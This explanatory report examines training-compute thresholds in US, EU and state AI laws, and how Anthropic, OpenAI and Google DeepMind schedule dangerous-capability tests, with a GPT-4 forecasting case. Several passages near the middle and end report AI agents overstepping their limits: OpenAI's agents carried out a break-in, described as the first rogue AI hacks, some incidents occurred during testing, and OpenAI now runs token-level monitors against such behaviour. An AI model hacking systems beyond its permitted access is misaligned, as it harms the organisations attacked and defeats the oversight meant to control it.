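4. A developer that cuts compute to stay below the line will usually get a weaker model.
5. Large training runs are expensive, so the rule spares small companies.
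6. Training compute is therefore a good way to select the models that deserve scrutiny.

The evidence is strongest for the link between compute and loss. Loss is much less closely tied to danger, and Heim and Koessler call compute an imperfect proxy for risk. But part of their case for compute thresholds doesn't depend on dangerous abilities. More people use and rely on a capable model, so its failures matter more.

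The claim that compute thresholds can be checked rests on the size of the training runs. At top speed, an Nvidia A100 chip performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. To reach 10^26 operations, a developer would need about 20,000 of these chips for half a year, and longer in practice because real training never reaches top speed. A company that rents out the chips can confirm roughly how much computation a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data.

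Parameter count would be a poor test, although it is even easier to measure than compute. A threshold of 100 billion parameters would have covered Gopher but not Chinchilla, a stronger model trained with about the same compute.

Caputo (2025) writes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that AI was easier to regulate while companies improved their models mainly by pretraining them with more compute and data. Governments could identify the few companies able to do this by tracking scarce chips and energy, and could use the scaling laws to roughly predict the size of advances. They could then focus regulation on those companies and leave ordinary users alone. Caputo thought this period was already ending.

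### What the rules require

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to tell the government when they were training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights (its parameters) from theft, and share the results of tests in which experts tried to make the model misbehave. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and a separate one for computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025.

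The European Union set its threshold ten times lower. Under Article 51 of its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The provider may argue that its model poses no such risk despite the compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and it can change the threshold without new legislation. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date when the Commission could begin fining providers.

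The Act left unclear which models count as general-purpose. Caputo asked in early 2025 whether GPT-3 or even GPT-2 was covered. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 gave a rule of thumb that a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, would be covered, but GPT-2 would not. Under another rule of thumb in the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute.

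California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, returned to the 10^26 threshold. According to the National Law Review, anyone who has trained a model above the threshold, or started to, is a "frontier developer" and must publish a transparency report when releasing such a model. A frontier developer with revenue above $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the law's requirements include publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk and reporting certain safety incidents. PolicyRisk summarizes catastrophic risk as a single incident likely to cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*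 notes that the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added the revenue test late, setting it at $100 million to avoid burdening startups. Amendments then raised it to $500 million, according to the committee's later analysis. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust who was covered. The state's technology department now makes annual recommendations, which only the legislature can act on.

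New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill set a threshold of 10^26 operations and a second test for models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, including the $500 million revenue test. The law takes effect in January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law.

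| Rule | Training operations | Other tests | Computation after pretraining | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | 10^23 for biological models | Not specified | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | Commission can designate other models | Included | Applies since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | More duties above $500 million revenue | Included | Applies since January 2026 |
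| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | $500 million revenue | Separate test for distilled models in the 2025 bill | Applies from January 2027 |

A federal threshold is still a proposal. In October 2026 the press obtained a draft bill, written by Anthropic, that would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs as saying the company had shared the text with a small number of congressional offices. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, instead objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley",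 in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

A rough calculation supports part of Sacks's complaint. If a modern chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million and a run of 10^25 about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. But a revenue test like California's would exempt most startups while leaving the lower threshold in place for large companies.

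### A worked example: Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and published both of the numbers that the calculation needs. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule C ≈ 6ND gives:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 380 times the Commission's figure for a general-purpose model and almost four times the threshold for systemic risk. It is only 38 percent of the American threshold. The same model is therefore presumed to pose systemic risk in Europe and isn't a frontier model in California. (Because Meta released it before the European duties began, the company has until August 2027 to comply.)

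Counting post-training doesn't change the result, because Meta would have needed another 6.2 × 10^25 operations to reach 10^26, or 1.6 times what it used for pretraining. Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning usually takes about 1 percent of pretraining compute, and up to 14 percent in the largest case they knew of.

Meta's revenue wouldn't bring it under SB 53 either if Llama 3.1 405B were its largest training run. The company earns far more than $500 million a year, but the law applies the revenue test only to companies that have trained a model above 10^26 operations. The law seems to regulate both models and the companies that make them, but it covers a company only because of a model the company has trained.

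The example also shows how algorithmic progress can make a fixed threshold outdated. If algorithmic progress is threefold a year, a developer in 2026 could match Llama 3.1 405B with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 10^24 if progress is sixfold. Both figures are below even the European threshold, so a model with the same abilities would no longer trigger the presumption.

### Did lawmakers rely on scaling research?

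The clearest evidence is in Recital 111 of the AI Act's preamble, which describes training compute as one of the relevant approximations for a model's capabilities, given the state of the art when the Act took effect. This restates the central claim of the scaling literature, though the recital cites no papers. It also says the threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission's impact assessment does not explain the choice of 10^25, because it dates from 2021 and negotiators added the threshold two years later.

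The evidence from California is more indirect. Senator Scott Wiener's July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, credits the recommendations of an expert group that Newsom convened. That shows experts influenced the bill, but doesn't establish where the threshold came from. The criteria for revising the law's definitions, listed on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, are more informative. The department should prefer definitions that are simple to apply, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know before training whether the law covers them. Heim and Koessler give nearly the same reasons for choosing compute. The department must also consider the scientific literature, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, and its first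 recommendations are due by January 1, 2027.

None of these laws uses a scaling formula, and it would be hard to derive a threshold from one. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 1.960 for a well-balanced model at 10^24 FLOP, 1.912 at 10^25 and 1.880 at 10^26. The predicted loss falls smoothly, so the formula doesn't identify a point at which models suddenly become dangerous. It supports the judgment that a model above the threshold is probably more capable than one below it, if both use similar methods, but lawmakers need other grounds for choosing the threshold.

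Lawmakers therefore needed the general finding that capability rises with compute far more than the exact constants. The scaling papers supported it with controlled experiments that separated the effect of compute from that of better methods. Without the papers, lawmakers might still have inferred it from GPT-3, which was much larger and much better than GPT-2, but a few such examples can't separate the two effects. A private briefing from a company might have been enough for an executive order, but a legislature has to defend its choices in public, and it would have had little evidence to show opponents who doubted the finding.

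### Hooker's objections

The best-known criticism is *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) by Sara Hooker, then head of the research laboratory at the AI company Cohere. Hooker observed that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number. Researchers are poor at predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so nobody could have known where to set the threshold. When she wrote, no released model had reached the American threshold. She concluded that governments were guarding against hypothetical future models while current ones already caused harm, and asked them to specify the risks they had in mind.

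She also argues that the relationship between compute and performance is changing quickly. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, which the much smaller Llama 3 8B easily outperformed less than a year later. Falcon has 22 times as many parameters but used only about five times as much training compute, because it trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama 3 8B trained on about 15 trillion. A fivefold difference is still large, given that the European and American thresholds differ by a factor of ten.

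Another objection is that a developer can choose a favorable way to count compute if the law doesn't specify which operations count. Executive Order 14110 had this weakness. The later laws are more specific, at least about training after the main run.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misdescribes what the thresholds do. In their view, a threshold should be an initial filter. A company whose model crosses it should have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the results should determine which safeguards the company needs. The European duties mostly fit this description. If a model above the threshold turns out to be harmless, the result is some unnecessary paperwork and testing.

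The reply works well against the objection that thresholds catch too many models. It is less convincing about models that fall below the threshold, because a regulator that never examines a model can't discover that the filter wrongly excluded it. The European Commission can partly remedy this by designating models individually, but California's technology department can only recommend that the legislature change the definition.

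Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with one that moves automatically to cover a certain percentile of the models released each year. She would also combine compute with other measures in an index of risk. Forecasts of how many models will qualify support a moving threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. Epoch AI likewise concludes that regulators must either cope with many models or raise a fixed threshold over time.

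However, raising the threshold to keep the number of covered models manageable could exempt models that are more dangerous than those it originally covered. Heim and Koessler recognize that better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while growing numbers of covered companies, or evidence that models near the threshold are harmless, are reasons to raise it. A percentile rule avoids having to choose a fixed amount of compute, but it ranks models against each other, so a model can lose coverage because other models have grown, even though it is no safer than before.

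### Reasoning models and computation at run time

Reasoning models complicate the thresholds, both through their extra reinforcement learning and through the computation they use to answer each question.

Heim and Koessler had advised regulators to count pretraining alone. They argued that post-training used little compute, that developers repeated it too often to keep measuring it, and that the scaling laws described only pretraining. Yet they also cited estimates that post-training could improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Recital 111 instead includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, and SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The broader count now looks like the better choice, because reinforcement learning has become a much larger part of training, but it weakens the scientific basis for the total. Adding pretraining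 and post-training operations together treats them as equal, and no published scaling law shows that they are.

No threshold counts computation at run time. Llama 3.1 405B performs about 8 × 10^11 operations for each token it produces, or roughly two for each parameter, so a direct answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 8 × 10^14. A similar model that works through a problem for a million tokens before answering uses a thousand times as much. It may solve much harder problems as a result, but its training compute does not change. Caputo doubted that the words "cumulative compute used for training" in Article 51 could be read broadly enough to cover this effect.

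*Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might regulate AI at run time, found that every existing threshold depended on training compute and that none created a duty based on run-time compute. It still recommends training thresholds as a first screen, because a model must be trained before anyone can run it and a strong base model generally gains more from extra thinking time than a weak one. But these thresholds are becoming less useful for ranking models. When a regulator compares models just above and just below a threshold, the difference in training may be less informative than how much computation each customer can afford to use.

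### Claude models below the American threshold

A much harder test came on December 4, 2026, when Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier of capabilities, took less than 10^26 operations to train. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) quotes the further remark that many models used "considerably less" and reports a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. California also counts those stages, so including them doesn't put these models above the threshold.

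On these figures, most of the year's Claude models are not frontier models under SB 53, and Anthropic could release them without the transparency reports the law requires. The company itself is probably still covered. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same discussion, points out that Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models, so the largest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26. One such training run would make Anthropic a large frontier developer. But the framework it would then have to publish applies to its frontier models, so its smaller models would remain outside the law.

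The European threshold probably works better. Anthropic would have had to train a model with less than 10^25 operations to escape the presumption of systemic risk, and even then the Commission could designate it. Kaplan's figures may also help explain why Anthropic's draft bill used 10^25, since a federal law with California's threshold of 10^26 would have missed most of the company's models.

A few days earlier, Sacks had again objected to a cutoff of 10^25 operations and put leading models at around 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). A few unreleased or especially large models may have reached that level, but most Claude models used no more than a tenth of that compute. Specialists had also guessed too high. Nesov had estimated the initial training of the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 operations and lowered his estimate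 after the disclosure. Outsiders could calculate the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B in one line because Meta published its size and token count. Anthropic publishes neither for Claude, so a regulator has to rely on the company's own figure or obtain records from whoever supplied the chips.

The disclosure also bears on international agreements. The forum post mentions Plan A, a proposal under which companies would share algorithmic advances openly while governments monitored every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. The plan would be safe only if small, unmonitored clusters couldn't produce dangerous models. If frontier models need less compute than the plan's designers thought, a secret project becomes easier. Nesov replied that much depends on how capable a model must be to be dangerous. He guessed that matching the first version of Fable would still take about 10^26 operations,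 even with the newest methods. That would leave some room for monitoring, though each year of algorithmic progress would reduce it.

One alternative is to regulate large developers, easily identified by their total spending, regardless of how they trained any particular model. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At the prices assumed above, that would pay for about 70 training runs of 10^26 operations. A spending test would have covered all of Anthropic's models, including those below the threshold. It would miss a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply, so it would work best alongside a test for individual models. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on implementing SB 53, treats which companies to cover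 as a question California still has to settle.

A safety law can cover the right company and still miss an incident if the duties it imposes are too narrow. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to the summer's break-in by OpenAI's agents, and that Wiener called the omission a mistake. OpenAI's revenue is far above $500 million, so the gap probably lay in the law's definition of a reportable incident, which a different compute threshold wouldn't have changed. In November 2026 the state announced next steps toward mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

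## Company safety policies that tie testing to compute growth

Several AI companies promise to test their models regularly for dangerous abilities, and in 2023 and 2024 the leading ones measured the intervals between tests in compute. Laws such as California's SB 53 set a fixed threshold for training compute, but a company that keeps training larger models also has to decide how much larger a model can get before the last test results are out of date.

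The companies make these promises in frontier safety frameworks, published policies that tie safeguards to dangerous abilities. Anthropic released the first in September 2023 with help from METR, then called ARC Evals, which described the idea a few days later. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* recounts this history. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers that had published such a policy.

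### How Anthropic's first policy worked

In September 2023, Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy that focused on catastrophes, meaning events in which an AI model directly causes thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

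| Level | What the model can do | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe (a chess program, for example) | None |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, such as giving bioweapon information too unreliable to use | Basic security, rules for users, training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help | Security that non-state attackers are unlikely to defeat; no release until expert testers fail to get dangerous help |
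| ASL-4 | Left undefined | Anthropic promised a definition before it trained an ASL-3 model |

Anthropic placed Claude 2, then its latest model, at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). The company promised to pause training if a model was about to reach a level whose security measures weren't ready.

To keep that promise, Anthropic had to notice when a model was approaching ASL-3. Thorough tests take a long time, partly because testers may have to fine-tune the model to bring out its abilities, so nobody can run them continuously. Anthropic therefore committed to testing "after every 4x jump in effective compute, including if this occurs mid-training", and also "every 3 months to monitor fine-tuning/tooling/etc improvements". Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods, and Anthropic proposed to track it through measures such as the model's loss on unseen text. The three-month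 rule was for improvements that need little new compute, such as better software tools.

Anthropic also aimed to build a safety buffer into the tests, so that a model would trigger them with about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous.

If the tests flagged a model before the next level's security measures were in place, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. It could write new tests if the old ones were too cautious. If the model was close to the next level, Anthropic would keep training paused until the safeguards were ready. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights immediately, and its leaders would decide whether to delete them.

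### Why the buffer has to exceed the interval

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at an effective compute of 6 × 10^26 FLOP, although nobody knows this in advance. With a sixfold buffer, the warning tests trip at 10^26. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model just below 10^26 and finds nothing. The next test comes at four times that amount, just under 4 × 10^26, and trips when the model is at about two-thirds of the dangerous amount of compute.

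Without a buffer, the tests would trip only at the dangerous level itself. A model just below 6 × 10^26 would seem safe, and the next test would come at almost 2.4 × 10^27, four times too late. In general:

worst case at the next test = interval / buffer

Dividing the testing interval by the safety buffer gives the share of the dangerous level that a model can reach before its next test. An interval of 4 and a buffer of 6 give 0.67. If the result is above 1, a model can become dangerous between tests.

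The remaining factor of 1.5 allows time for testing. Suppose the company now spends 100 days training a model with 10^27 operations, using the same methods and a constant number of chips. Training reaches 4 × 10^26 operations on day 40 and the dangerous level on day 60. If training continues during the tests, the testers have 20 days to finish. If the company used twice as many chips, they would have only 10 days, so the same buffer leaves less time for testing when training is faster.

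This arithmetic assumes that tests in the middle of training are accurate. Anthropic acknowledged that a partly trained model may do worse than expected for its compute because it hasn't been through all its fine-tuning. The company promised to do some fine-tuning before these tests and relied on the buffer to cover the rest of the error.

Gains from post-training are harder to account for. The range that Heim and Koessler cited starts at a fivefold gain. Combined with a fourfold increase in compute, that makes a twentyfold increase, far more than the buffer. Anthropic's definition of effective compute includes better fine-tuning, so a fivefold gain from post-training should trigger a test by itself. But the measure Anthropic suggested, loss on unseen text, misses most of what post-training adds. Testing under the three-month rule would have had to catch the improvement instead.

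### OpenAI's and Google's intervals

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023. Under it, OpenAI rated each model as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI would release a model only if the risk after safeguards was medium or below, and would develop it further only if that risk was high or below. It promised to test as often as necessary, including "whenever there is a >2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough".

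Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. The framework defines dangerous levels of capability, called Critical Capability Levels, in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. For example, a model reaches one of these levels if it could make algorithmic progress at a leading laboratory about three times as fast. Google aimed to test its models "every 6x in effective compute and for every 3 months of fine-tuning progress".

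| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2023 | Google DeepMind, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute interval | 4x | 2x | 6x |
| Calendar interval | 3 months | None | 3 months of fine-tuning |
| Stated buffer | 6x | None | 6x |
| Tests while effective compute grows a hundredfold | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Worst case at the next test, as a share of the dangerous level | 67% | Unknown | 100% |

OpenAI had the shortest testing interval but stated no buffer, so we can't judge how safe the interval was. It planned to rely on forecasts for warning instead. In one example scenario, staff discover a better way to prompt a model, update their scaling estimates and project that a model in training will reach the critical level in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI then stops training until it has safeguards. A good forecast gives more notice than a buffer would, but if an ability appears without warning, a company with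 no buffer may find out too late.

Google's buffer is the same size as the interval between its tests, so in the worst case a model will have just reached the critical level when the next test is due, leaving no time for the testing itself. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the buffer as "at least" sixfold, and Google could have designed its tests to trigger earlier, but it didn't commit to doing so.

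None of the companies explained in these documents how it chose a twofold, fourfold or sixfold increase in compute. Anthropic wrote that higher safety levels might require a test at every doubling.

### How the companies changed the triggers

All three companies have since dropped their compute intervals.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect that October, kept the fourfold compute trigger for testing but extended the calendar interval from three months to six and removed the sixfold buffer. Anthropic explained both changes in a later changelog. The three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods, and the company didn't think the science of evaluations was mature enough to predict confidently how large the buffer should be. Staff now had to argue that a model was far enough from a dangerous level and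 estimate informally how more scaling would change its results.

To design a test with a sixfold compute buffer, a company has to know how a model trained with a sixth of the dangerous amount of compute would perform on it. That requires a scaling law for dangerous abilities, but the published laws predict loss.

Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026. The July version does not set a testing interval based on compute. Instead, the company publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed.

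Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was competition. It argues that if one company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic therefore separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still promises to delay development in certain cases, for instance if it has a highly capable model and a clear lead. Competition explains why Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause, but not why it also dropped the compute interval. The exact timing of tests does matter less, though, when a result no longer stops training automatically.

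The policy still uses effective compute to measure the speed of progress. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that automates AI research. A company could cross it if the pace of progress doubled, AI was plausibly a substantial cause and further acceleration seemed likely. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the pace, it grows 81-fold in a year.

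A calendar schedule does not adjust when compute grows faster. At ninefold growth a year, effective compute grows by a factor of 1.7 in three months and 3 in six months, so the Risk Reports come more often than the old fourfold tests would have. At 81-fold a year, the factors are 3 and 9, so a model could outgrow the old sixfold buffer between reports. Tests tied to compute growth would automatically have come sooner. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic makes this a practical concern. Anthropic can test more often than it publishes, and the extra analyses may fill the gap, but its own staff decide which models are significantly more capable.

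Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) ties testing to releases. The company fully assesses a new frontier model "prior to the first external deployment", and reassesses later versions if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. To judge whether they have, staff look at characteristics such as size and benchmark scores after each round of post-training. Google still keeps a safety buffer, though without a fixed number, by setting alert thresholds below each critical level. It may move these thresholds or test more often if progress speeds up. The framework's version history gives no reason for dropping the sixfold compute interval.

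OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to "any new or updated deployment" with a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous level. OpenAI wrote that progress in reasoning could "unlock new capabilities without as much training", which allowed more frequent releases and required tests that staff could run quickly. OpenAI also dropped the low and medium ratings. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on LessWrong, objected that these ratings had helped people compare how dangerous different models were.

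OpenAI's argument about reasoning is probably the best argument against testing at compute intervals. A company that measured effective compute by pretraining loss alone might have seen little reason to test between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because their losses are so close. OpenAI never said how it measured effective compute, so it is unclear whether its own trigger would have failed in this way.

However, release dates are a poor guide to danger when a model can do harm before its release. In 2023 OpenAI promised to test models before, during and after training. Under the 2025 version of its policy, it tests a model during development only if its forecasts suggest a risk of severe harm at that stage. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded to the break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 and to early evidence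 that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Automated detectors now check every token that its more capable models generate in reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough systems. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computation as the activity it monitors. This monitoring is continuous, but it looks for bad behavior, whereas the older tests looked for abilities that a model might not have used yet, so a company needs both. More frequent tests alone might not have prevented the summer's incidents, some of which happened during testing.

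Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the framework, most of which dated from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the critical levels. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, organizes its safeguards by stage, from research to internal use to release. The trigger is again in training, but it is now a decision to continue a run rather than an amount of compute.

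### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short voluntary agreement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons.
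2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that oversees all of this and receives the reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as self-regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

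Neither account mentions a compute figure, a dangerous level or a testing interval. The accord is about who should check a company's work, while the policies of 2023 and 2024 were mostly about when to test and what to do with the result. The accord could strengthen those policies, because Anthropic's first one relied largely on the company's own staff and governing bodies to check compliance. But it leaves each company to decide how specific its testing rules are, and that affects what an auditor can check. If a company's controls require a test after every fourfold rise in effective compute, an auditor can establish whether the test took place, but if they only require tests "when appropriate", the auditor can only offer an opinion.

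### Did the policies need public scaling laws?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could have scheduled their tests without any published research, because each had private training results that were more relevant to its own models. The two researchers listed first on the 2020 paper on scaling laws are now at Anthropic, and Google DeepMind produced the Chinchilla paper.

The companies still drew on public work to explain their policies. Anthropic's testing rules link to OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws. Google linked to the 2017 paper by Hestness and colleagues, so its use of scaling laws probably didn't depend on OpenAI's publications.

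Publication helped outsiders more, because they can use the public formulas to check parts of the policies. Google estimated that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. The Chinchilla paper's exponents give a factor of 2.3 to 2.4, within Google's range, while the 2020 paper's would have given 3.7. Outsiders can also roughly compare the three intervals in a common unit.

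Checking whether a company has kept to its interval is much harder. Suppose its newest model used three times as much training compute as a model it tested a year earlier. If methods improved threefold in that year, effective compute rose ninefold, and Anthropic's original rule required one test during that growth. If methods improved sixfold, effective compute rose 18-fold, and the rule required two. Published estimates include both rates, and for Claude models an outsider would also have to guess the training compute.

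The definitions of effective compute add to the problem. OpenAI used the term in 2023 without defining it. Anthropic defined it, roughly, as the compute a model would have taken without improvements in method. Google defines it as a measure of performance that uses scaling laws to combine model size, data, compute and algorithmic progress. The ideas are similar, but two companies could apply them and get different numbers for the same model.

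Measuring compute growth through loss also requires great precision. Starting from a well-balanced model at 10^25 FLOP, the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts that four times the compute lowers the loss by 0.021 and six times lowers it by 0.026. An error of 0.005 in the predicted loss is enough to confuse Anthropic's fourfold test interval with its sixfold buffer. A company can reduce the error by fitting a curve to its own models and always using the same test text, but outsiders don't have the curve and usually don't have the text.

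In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz worried that a company could treat its safety requirements as boxes to tick and so lose most of their value. He also thought that OpenAI's practice of learning from each release was most likely to fail when something changed abruptly. Testing at fixed intervals of effective compute has the same weakness, since a sixfold buffer doesn't help if an ability goes from harmless to dangerous within a single doubling. *Responsible Scaling*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes that companies instead set numerical thresholds for the risk itself, with the threshold for ASL-3 a hundred times lower than the one for ASL-4. That would make the levels easier to compare, but the probability of a catastrophe is probably even harder to estimate than effective compute.

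The companies have mostly responded by changing the rules. Anthropic conceded that it couldn't justify an exact buffer, and Google and OpenAI switched to triggers that are easier to observe, namely benchmark scores and releases. Outsiders can see that a company has released a model and can often test it, so the newer triggers are better in that respect. They are worse for models that a company uses only internally, because the public may not know they exist.

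Outside reviewers could cover some of those cases. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate the company's alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from the inside. Anthropic has promised an outside review whenever a Risk Report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic's reviewers will see almost everything and may publish their criticisms, but they must not disclose confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. They could tell the public whether Anthropic tests its models often enough, but the public would not have the figures to check their answer.

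## Predicting abilities before training: GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview

Regular testing can catch a dangerous ability only once a model has it or is close to having it. If a company could predict a model's abilities before training, it would have more time to prepare safeguards and could decide not to train the model. OpenAI made the best-known public attempt at such predictions with GPT-4 in March 2023.

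### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts, one of the model's loss and one of its ability to write code. OpenAI made them mainly because it couldn't do much tuning on a model that large. Its engineers tuned small models instead and needed to know that the results would hold for the large one.

For the loss, OpenAI trained small models by the same methods, none of them with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a curve to their results:

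L(C) = aC^b + c

C is training compute, c is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and b is negative, so the loss falls toward c as compute grows. OpenAI measured the loss on its internal code, which was not in the training data. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results, and the final loss was very close to the curve.

The coding forecast used HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI averaged the negative logarithm of the pass rate over many problems and found that this average falls as a power law:

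−average of log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

Here α and k are positive constants. As in the loss, the logarithm makes a problem the model rarely solves count heavily, while one it always solves adds nothing. OpenAI based this forecast on small models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It published a graph for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. Forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

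The 15 hardest of the 164 problems matter most for safety, because small models would probably also succeed very rarely at a dangerous new ability. The method works only if every small model solves every problem at least once, since the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI guessed that the same law holds for the hardest problems but couldn't check, because very low pass rates take too many attempts to measure. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 tries, a tester needs tens of thousands of tries for a rough estimate.

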